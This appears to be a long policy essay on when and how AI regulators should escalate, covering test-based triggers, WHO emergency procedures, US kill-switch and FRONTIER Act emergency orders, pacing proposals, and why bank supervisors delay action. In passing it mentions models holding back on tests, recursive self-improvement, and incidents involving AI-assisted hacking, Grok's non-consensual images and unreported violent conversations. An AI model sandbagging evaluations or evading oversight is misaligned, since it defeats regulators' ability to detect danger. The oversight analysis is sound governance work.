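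Real tests are rarely independent. Two sets of questions may both have leaked into the training data, or a model that holds back in one simulated network may hold back in another. If the second test simply reproduces the first result half of the time, two flags raise the probability of danger to only 45%. If it does so 90% of the time, they raise it to 34%, so the second test adds almost nothing. A second test is more informative when it provides a different kind of evidence, such as an expert-led trial on real software.

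### Putting a figure on the loss

L is the hardest number to find. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer one way to estimate it. For each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempted attacks, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference and add up the routes. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for downloadable weights.

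The formula gives about $68 billion of additional cyber harm a year for a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues warn that the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result is proportional to that estimate. It leaves out any benefit to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature.

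Even a figure this rough can be useful. Suppose that a needless escalation costs $1 billion (an invented number) and that a missed alarm leaves a dangerous model on public access for a year. The cutoff is then about 1.5%, and it ranges from 0.7% to 6.9% across the estimates for the cost of cybercrime. A flagged model with a 32% chance of being dangerous is well above that whole range. But the highest tolerable q for the panel ranges from 1.2% to 12.4%, so we can't tell whether a panel with a 5% error rate would help. Uncertainty about L therefore weakens the case for a review much more than the case for acting on the flag.

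It would still be unwise to recalculate the formula for each model and let the result trigger the duty. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions, and note that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. They prefer to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds.

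Anterola and colleagues also do not base their proposed trigger on the dollar figure. The trigger's lowest step requires stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the 32-step range The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with the token budget and number of runs fixed beforehand. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. That precaution doesn't work, because a single success in ten runs puts the lower end at about 0.3%, which is enough to trigger the duty. A model with a true success rate of only 5% would therefore trigger it in 40% of ten-run tests. Such a sensitive trigger is defensible if the first duty is light and the cutoff is low.

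### Slow evidence on biological risk

When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. An attacker has to complete several stages, some of them physical, but most existing tests measure knowledge. A model might help greatly with planning but hardly at all with the laboratory work that limits most attempts.

The best way to find out whether AI models help novices do laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half also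 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result offers little reassurance, because so few people succeeded that AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it (the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62). Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

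The effect of an automatic trigger based on this trial would have depended heavily on its wording. A rule based on the core sequence would have imposed no duty, but one based on cell culture among participants who attended nearly every session would have, because 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues chose the core sequence as their main measure in advance, which is the right way to avoid picking a convenient result afterwards, but it proved too difficult to be informative. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

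Under the cutoff formula, the trial's main result should do little to reassure a regulator. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose that a doubling counts as dangerous and that the trial would wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. If another test had already flagged a model, a null result from this trial would lower the probability of danger from 32% to about 24%, which is still five times the cutoff at L = 20C. A panel that treated the null result as a rebuttal would make the kind of error that q measures.

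The trial was also slow. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the participants had not used. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their results as a worst-case estimate. If a duty took effect only after such a trial, it would apply to each model after its successor was on sale, so biological triggers have to rely on quicker and weaker evidence. Trials can then show whether the thresholds for the quicker tests are set correctly.

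### What repeated false alarms do

We have assumed so far that a false alarm costs C and has no further effect, but it costs more if it makes people take the next alarm less seriously. Suppose each false alarm has a 1% chance of causing someone to ignore a later true one. If L = 20C, this adds 0.2C to the cost of each false alarm and raises the cutoff from 4.8% to 5.7%. The panel also becomes slightly more useful, with a tolerable q of about 10%.

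The best measurements of this effect come from American tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

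Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people soon after severe weather in their county. When the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people took protective action were about 18% lower. But people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not track the real ratio, so it is unclear how the ratio could have influenced them, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. However, the average ratio in their counties was about 87%, which left few places with reliable warnings for comparison. On balance, the effect is probably real,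 but its size is uncertain.

Fatigue from false alarms may work differently for AI. People can choose whether to take shelter after a warning, but a developer can't lawfully ignore a required audit because the last three found nothing. Fatigue is more likely to affect the officials who enforce the requirement and the legislators who can weaken it.

Something similar seems to have happened to the tornado forecasters after deadly tornadoes in the spring of 2011 led to calls for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) shows that forecasters gave advance warning of about 70% of tornadoes in 2011 but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. False alarms also fell, while the forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones did not change. Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters had begun to demand more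 evidence before issuing a warning. In their model, when about three in four warnings are false, lowering the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points.

In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, prepared for the US Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the agency's official targets. The service met its goal for false alarms in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and warning time. They could not establish the cause, so the raised threshold remains the most likely explanation, but it is unproven. An AI regulator would face stronger pressure to reduce false alarms at the expense of missing real dangers, because a dangerous model that escaped an audit may go unnoticed for years, while everyone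 notices a tornado that arrives without a warning.

### A trigger that may have caused selling

People may also behave differently because they know where the trigger is. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day (BOFIT, *Weekly Review 1/2016*, 2016). The circuit breaker closed the markets on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. By then, Shanghai shares had fallen 12% since the end of December.

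Critics argued that the rule hastened the selling it was meant to stop. Once prices had fallen 5%, anyone who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the fall reached 7%. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the two levels were too low and too close together. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reported that the regulator defended the rule on the Tuesday and said the market needed time to adapt. The regulator suspended the rule on the Thursday evening. It denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Some later analysis of intraday prices found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before the trigger, so the critics may have been wrong about the cause.

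If they were right, C was much larger than assumed, because the trigger created part of the danger it was responding to. Although an AI developer differs from a crowd of frightened sellers, it can also watch its scores approach a threshold and rush out a release before the duty begins. Legislators can reduce that temptation by applying the duty to models already on the market. They can also space the steps far enough apart that a developer facing an audit does not expect a halt the following week.

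## Discretionary triggers: how a regulator or expert panel decides

Since 2007, the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, have allowed the Director-General of the World Health Organization to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This trigger is discretionary, and no number of cases or deaths produces a declaration automatically. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations to governments, for example on screening travellers.

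A discretionary escalation usually has six steps: someone raises an alert, officials gather evidence, experts advise, an authorised person decides, that person gives reasons, and the affected party may appeal. At each step, judgment can add something that a test score can't.

### From an alert to an appeal

The alert in WHO's system is partly automatic. A government must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases, it first answers the four questions in a decision instrument: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO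 within 24 hours.

The same four questions apply to any other event that might concern other countries, including an illness with no known cause. This open category matters most for unforeseen dangers. Nobody could have put COVID-19 on a list in 2019, but a cluster of unexplained pneumonia was plainly unusual. An AI rule tied to a cyber range has no such category, so it will miss a model that is dangerous in a way the range does not test.

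AI regulators depend mostly on developers to alert them, although the EU's AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists do so. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, so the developer has to decide which deadline applies.

Officials can gather evidence about what a score means. WHO, for example, can ask the government concerned to verify an unofficial report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI regulator looking at the Zero Energy results could ask how the router error affected them, which safeguards will be active on release, and who will have access.

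The Director-General then convenes an emergency committee from a standing roster of experts. The committee normally includes someone nominated by the affected country. A committee can weigh evidence that has no common scale, such as a laboratory finding and a doctor's report from a single hospital. A committee on AI might have to compare a benchmark score with one alarming incident.

The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. The regulations list what the Director-General must consider, including the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risk of disrupting international traffic, but they give none of these a fixed weight. This lets the Director-General take account of the harm an alarm would cause, but it also makes the decision hard to predict.

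WHO publishes the emergency committee's views along with the Director-General's decision. No court hears appeals, though an affected country can propose that the emergency end. The lack of an appeal is tolerable because the recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. An order to stop training a model would be binding and very expensive, so the developer would need a proper appeal. Expiry dates also offer limited protection, since repeated renewals kept the polio emergency that WHO declared in May 2014 going for more than a decade.

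### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

WHO's decisions on three outbreaks show how loosely a declaration follows the number of cases.

| Decision | Reported cases | Committee's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, August 2014 | About 1,800 | Unanimously in favour | Emergency declared |
| COVID-19, 23 January 2020 | Fewer than 600 | Divided, so wait | No declaration |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 | In favour | Emergency declared |
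| Mpox, June 2022 | About 3,000 | Against | No declaration |
| Mpox, July 2022 | More than 16,000 | No consensus | Emergency declared |

The delay in declaring Ebola an emergency in 2014 occurred before the expert committee met. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea in March, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that it was out of control, but the Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene a committee until 6 August. The committee agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Whoever decides when the committee meets therefore also exercises discretion, and this is less visible than the final decision because there are no minutes if no meeting is held.

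The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, followed its advice to wait. The committee met again on 30 January, after the virus had begun to spread between people in several countries outside China, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The week's delay may have mattered less than governments' inaction after the declaration, since the panel also found that many of them did little during February.

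In July 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency even though, by his account, nine members of the emergency committee opposed doing so and six supported it. WHO published the arguments on both sides. Opponents argued that the disease was rarely severe, that most cases were in a small number of countries, and that a declaration might stigmatise men who have sex with men, the group most affected. Supporters argued that the outbreak met the legal definition and that the disease might become permanently established in new places. Both sides had seen the same case counts, and much of their disagreement was about what a declaration would achieve. Expertise in viruses does not settle that question, so it made sense for an accountable official to make the final decision.

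If 1,000 reported cases had automatically triggered an emergency declaration, it would have come weeks earlier for Ebola and mpox and several days earlier for COVID-19. The same rule would also have triggered declarations for many ordinary outbreaks of cholera and measles. A rule-maker could exclude those diseases by name, but a list of exceptions works only for diseases that people already understand.

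### The all-or-nothing alarm

Until recently WHO had only one level of emergency. In January 2020, several members of its emergency committee thought it too early to declare an emergency when the only choice was yes or no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A panel commissioned by WHO to review the Ebola response had made a similar suggestion in 2015. If the only step is drastic, experts will reasonably demand strong evidence before advising it, and they have no milder warning to recommend in the meantime.

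In June 2024, governments amended the regulations to add a second, higher level called a "pandemic emergency". The changes took effect in September 2025. An event qualifies if it already counts as an international emergency, comes from a communicable disease, and meets four further conditions. It must have spread widely within and between several countries, exceeded what their health systems can handle, and caused substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The event must also require rapid and fair international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General decides this too, after hearing the committee.

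The new level would have separated COVID-19 from mpox, but it does not help a committee that is unsure whether to issue any alert. Negotiators considered an "early action alert" below the emergency level but left it out of the final text. An AI regulator should probably put most of its steps at the lower end instead, where a mistaken escalation means some paperwork or an audit for the developer.

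### Eight criteria and ten AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed from WHO's regulations and from financial rules to write criteria for escalating AI incidents internationally. An assessor takes each incident through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
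3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
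7. Did irreversible harm in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, or "discard", which calls for no international response. Like WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report, the third criterion requires escalation before anyone has confirmed harm.

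Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the outcome would change. They classified five incidents as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

The criteria worked less well where small harms added up. At the peak of one incident, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, but a single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. In another case, roughly 500,000 people a week had ChatGPT conversations that showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but nobody can say whether the harm in any one conversation would have happened without the AI. The fourth criterion solved the problem in both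 cases by letting the assessor group the individual images or conversations.

The severity scale caused a second problem. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated at the severity step, which requires level 4, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The escalations therefore seem to have depended on the assessors' view of the overall harm. That view is reasonable, but another assessor could have followed the written criteria just as faithfully and stopped at level 3.

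Ongoing harms were harder still. Psychological harm among a chatbot's users has no start date and occurs in many countries at once, so it always meets the cross-border criteria. Treating it as a trigger would therefore keep the trigger permanently active, but excluding it would leave the harm undetected. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires a baseline, and only the developers currently have the data to build one.

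In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case did not meet the criteria because AI had not caused the attack, but someone with discretion could still have pursued the obvious question of whether developers pass on warnings.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Giving the same files to separate teams and counting how often they agree would better measure how much the criteria constrain judgment, but nobody has done this yet. The exercise is more convincing as a criticism of existing law. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By then it is too late to prevent the harm, and the developer usually can't see what the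 thieves do after the theft, even though it can see the theft itself.

### Emergency powers over AI in the United States

On 18 November 2026, California's government published recommendations that would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would need verified protocols for shutting their models down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

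These are recommendations, so the legislature still has to decide which official would give the order, what counts as an emergency and how quickly a company could challenge it. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives incident reports under SB 53 and advised on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

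A day after California's announcement, three members of Congress from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process and are still taking comments on the bill's text. How much the authority restrains developers, and how much discretion officials have in using it, will depend on how that text defines "serious" and "immediate".

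Two federal bills from July specify who decides. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a page from Representative Ted Lieu's office. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure in enough detail to compare it with WHO's.

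| Step | WHO emergency | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Governments notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event | Developers report critical incidents, and a licensed verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |
| Evidence | WHO seeks verification and can use unofficial reports | The verifier can see the developer's unredacted records at any time |
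| Expert advice | An emergency committee advises | The verifier gives its own assessment |
| Decision | Director-General | Secretary of Commerce |
| Reasons | WHO publishes the committee's views | The order states its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it |
| Appeal | None, but recommendations lapse after three months | A hearing and then the federal courts, and orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |

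The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow this. A final order would need a written finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. At the hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

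The weak point is the definition of "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the catastrophe is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could have made a case against Astra on the day OpenAI rated it Critical, and OpenAI could have replied that its safeguards meant the risk was not material. A court might read the word more narrowly, but until one did, the Secretary would have a good deal of discretion.

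The alert also has a gap, because only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must hire a verifier. The Secretary might learn about a smaller company's model only from the company's own reports. The bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing verifiers. The summary mentions no role for them in emergency orders, so a Secretary with no technical background might have to decide between a verifier and a developer who disagree, without a third opinion.

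Ninety days is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra 77 days after it declared Astra Critical. An order against one model could still be in force when the model's successor arrives, and the Secretary would have to decide whether the successor needed its own finding.

Even so, a power designed for frontier AI is better than an improvised one. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the government acting against AI companies under laws that were not designed for frontier AI and give the companies no due process. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

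The bill could also interfere with California's plan, because it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in frontier-AI transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to shut down a model but lose the testing and reporting it would need to decide when to use that power. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors intend it as a minimum that states may exceed, which would avoid the problem.

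### Deciding how fast AI research may go

An emergency order deals with one model, while *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considers how the government could slow frontier AI development across the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the paper after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking for government support for tools to pace AI development. They offer four options, which they describe as tentative and which divide the decisions differently.

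The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government would order the pause and could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Once begun, the pause needs little technical judgment, but someone has to decide when to start and end it.

Under the second option, companies would have to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Outside auditors would check the allocations. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would make it hard to hide capabilities work there, so the auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would measure how fast capabilities were growing and adjust the percentages.

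The third option limits which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is the most mechanical of the four options, because an auditor can check when a model finished training more easily than how dangerous it is. The auditor still has to know which models the researchers are using.

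The fourth option depends almost entirely on judgment. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The time unit matters a great deal, because a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option if the government implements it well, because a company could earn permission to move faster by choosing safer methods. They also consider it the most vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, because the estimates are subjective. They recommend starting with the simpler options and choosing only one of the second and third, which gives assessors time to learn before anything important depends on their estimates.

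### Making discretion reviewable

A court or legislature can review a decision only if it has a standard to compare it with, and written criteria provide one even when they contain no numbers. WHO's four questions require judgment, but a government that answers yes to two of them and does not notify WHO has clearly broken the rule. Decisions under the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent risk would be easier to review if the definition also required the Secretary to address how soon the harm could occur, which safeguards were in place and how reliable the tests were.

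Deadlines matter most when no one has made a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier has 72 hours to refer a dangerous model, but the referral is only for the Secretary's "consideration", and the summary gives no date by which the Secretary must answer. An order must state reasons and go to Congress, but the Secretary could refuse to issue one, or take no action for months, without leaving any record. Requiring a written response within, say, seven days would make inaction as visible as action. Chan's delay in 2014 suggests that a similar deadline should apply to convening any expert panel.

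Publishing the experts' advice lets outsiders see whether the official followed it. But some AI evidence can't be public. For example, a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. The panel could publish its conclusions and give the full evidence to the court and the developer under seal.

When WHO released both sides of the mpox argument, readers could see that Tedros had chosen between two reasonable positions. If an AI panel recorded each member's advice and confidence, the regulator could also compare them with what happened later and estimate how often the panel wrongly clears dangerous models. A good estimate would require many cases, and frontier AI produces few, so the panel should also assess past or invented cases with known answers. Members may speak less freely if companies that might later employ them can read how they voted. Publishing the arguments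 and the vote count without names would reduce that pressure, and the regulator could still check each member's record if it kept the names privately.

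## Why authorities hold back or overreach

Officials can fail to act even when they have good evidence, clear legal power and a deadline. Economists have studied in detail why bank supervisors have so often left failing banks open, and their work suggests four causes. Officials may sincerely promise to act but later decide that acting is no longer worthwhile. They may fear that acting will expose an earlier mistake. The industry may have captured the authority, which then serves the companies it regulates. Or elected politicians may want to postpone the decision.

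These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they need different remedies. A long, fixed term protects an official from an angry president, but it doesn't stop the official from hoping for a job with the company under review. Banning such jobs would not influence an official who honestly concludes that escalating now would do more harm than good.

### Promises that stop paying

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can break a promise it made in good faith even if it is competent, well informed and concerned only with the public good. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so people build and the government then pays for the levees. Patents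 raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but if the government always allowed copying for that reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government makes the best choice in each period, taking earlier decisions as given and expecting to choose the same way later. In their two-period version, π₂ is the government's later policy, x₁ and x₂ are what people do in each period, and S is the benefit to society. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ leaves out the term

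(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The first factor measures how much people's early behaviour, x₁, depends on the policy they expect later. The second measures how much x₁ affects society, both directly and through what people do afterwards. Leaving out the product of these factors is harmless only if one of them is zero, even though the product seems irrelevant by the second period, when x₁ has already happened. This problem is called time inconsistency, and the article was one of two for which Kydland and Prescott received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

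Suppose an AI model reaches a warning threshold. Escalating would impose a burden of 10 now and prevent an expected harm of 15, so it is worth doing. But half of that harm would fall after the official's term, and the official ignores that half. The official therefore compares a burden of 10 with a prevented harm of 7.5 and waits.

This ordinary short-sightedness becomes a time-inconsistency problem when the developer foresees the official's decision. Suppose the developer bears the cost of escalation and can cut it from 10 to 6 by spending 2 on safeguards and record-keeping beforehand. If it prepares, the official weighs 7.5 against 6 and escalates, so the developer pays 8 in total. If it doesn't prepare, the official waits and the developer pays nothing. The developer therefore has a reason to stay unprepared, much as people have a reason to build on the flood plain.

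A more far-sighted official would solve the problem in this case but not in every case. The table shows the net benefit to society (the harm prevented minus all costs) when the expected harm is 15 and when it is 9.

| How the duty starts | Harm of 15 | Harm of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Official who counts half the harm | 0 | 0 |
| Official who counts all the harm | 7 | 0 |
| Official who counts half, with preparation compulsory | 7 | −2 |
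| Official who counts all, with preparation compulsory | 7 | 1 |
| Automatic trigger | 7 | 1 |

When the harm is 9, even an official who counts all of it won't impose a cost of 10 to prevent it, and the developer can rely on that. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the root cause. An automatic trigger works because the developer can't avoid the duty by being unready. Compulsory preparation, like a law against building on the flood plain, works equally well if the official is far-sighted. If the official is short-sighted, the developer may spend the 2 on preparation for nothing.

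An automatic trigger can also make things worse. It would impose costs of 8 even if the expected harm were only 5, whereas either official would rightly do nothing. Commitment is most valuable when developers can do a lot in advance to make escalation cheaper. Developers face the same temptation when they bind themselves, and Anthropic has dropped a commitment to pause.

### Reputation, capture and political pressure

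Closing a bank can mean admitting that the regulator should never have licensed it. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) describes an earlier model by Boot and Thakor in which regulators protect their reputations only for the sake of their careers and forbearance is never the best policy. An AI regulator could be in a similar position if it approved a model's safeguards and they later failed. It might delay ordering a halt because that would draw attention to the approval, and waiting would leave some chance that nobody noticed.

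Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for jobs in the industry, depend on its fees or rely on it for information. An AI regulator who needs the developer to explain every test result may come to see the risks as the developer does, even if neither intends this.

Elected politicians can pressure an authority without giving it an order, because they often control its budget and appointments. Voters notice the jobs that disappear when a bank closes, but they rarely notice the larger loss that an early closure prevented.

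A delayed closure is consistent with any of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which different officials judge the same institution under the same rules.

### Two sets of examiners for the same banks

In the United States, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting most state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that the same banks received from each kind of examiner between 1996 and 2010. Because the rotation follows a fixed schedule, a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient examiner, and federal examiners are no more likely to arrive when a bank is doing badly.

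Federal examiners made 62% of downgrades and state examiners made 38%. The federal share was 73% among banks that the Federal Reserve shared with the states and 60% among those that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) shared with them. State examiners also gave more upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, probably the part of the rating that depends most on judgment.

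State examiners' leniency seems to have contributed to bank distress. A bank was more likely to end up in severe distress when federal examiners had been tougher on it than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation larger made this about 40% more likely. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, although Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't establish cause. They found no sign that the tougher federal examinations slowed lending growth.

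Local economic conditions best explained the leniency. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The study can't show whether the examiners themselves worried about local jobs or whether politicians pressured them.

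Regulatory capture explained leniency less well. Measures of corruption in a state did not predict leniency. Examiners were also tougher in states where many of them later moved to private finance, perhaps because banks hired the best examiners. If examiners had gone easy on banks in the hope of being hired, those states should have been the most lenient.

This evidence doesn't rule out capture. In the 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues had concluded that capture could explain some of the differences, so the result may be sensitive to the choice of measures. The study also compares state examiners with federal ones, so it would miss any industry influence over both. And state examiners were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand. That pattern fits capture, concern for the local economy and lack of skill about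 equally well.

### Elections and weak banking systems

Elections provide a cleaner test of political pressure, because their dates rarely depend on the health of a particular bank. Liu and Ngo (2014) found that American banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The reduction was twice as large where the governor also controlled both houses of the legislature. Brown and Dinç (2005) found a similar pattern in emerging economies, where governments were more likely to take over or close failing banks shortly after an election than shortly before one.

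German politicians delayed rescues as well. Haselmann, Kick and Vig (2016), in *The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts*, studied savings banks that local politicians could rescue with public money. Banks were just as likely to get into distress before elections as at other times, but politicians were 30% less likely to inject money in the year before one. Politicians therefore seem to avoid any costly decision that voters will notice before an election, whether or not it helps the bank.

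Governments are also slower to act when many banks are weak. In *Too Many to Fail*, Brown and Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. Other institutions bought another 32, which the analysis accounts for because a weak bank may find a buyer before the government has to act. The rate of government action was about 15% to 40% higher when a country's other banks were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when relatively weak (at the 25th).

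The effect was stronger for larger banks and when the government had a large budget deficit. Banks that governments eventually took over or closed had lost an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that many had been in trouble for some time.

The leading AI developers are close enough in capability that several could cross a threshold within a few months of each other. A regulator who would halt one model might hesitate to halt all the leading models at once, even though the total danger would be greater.

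### When waiting is the better choice

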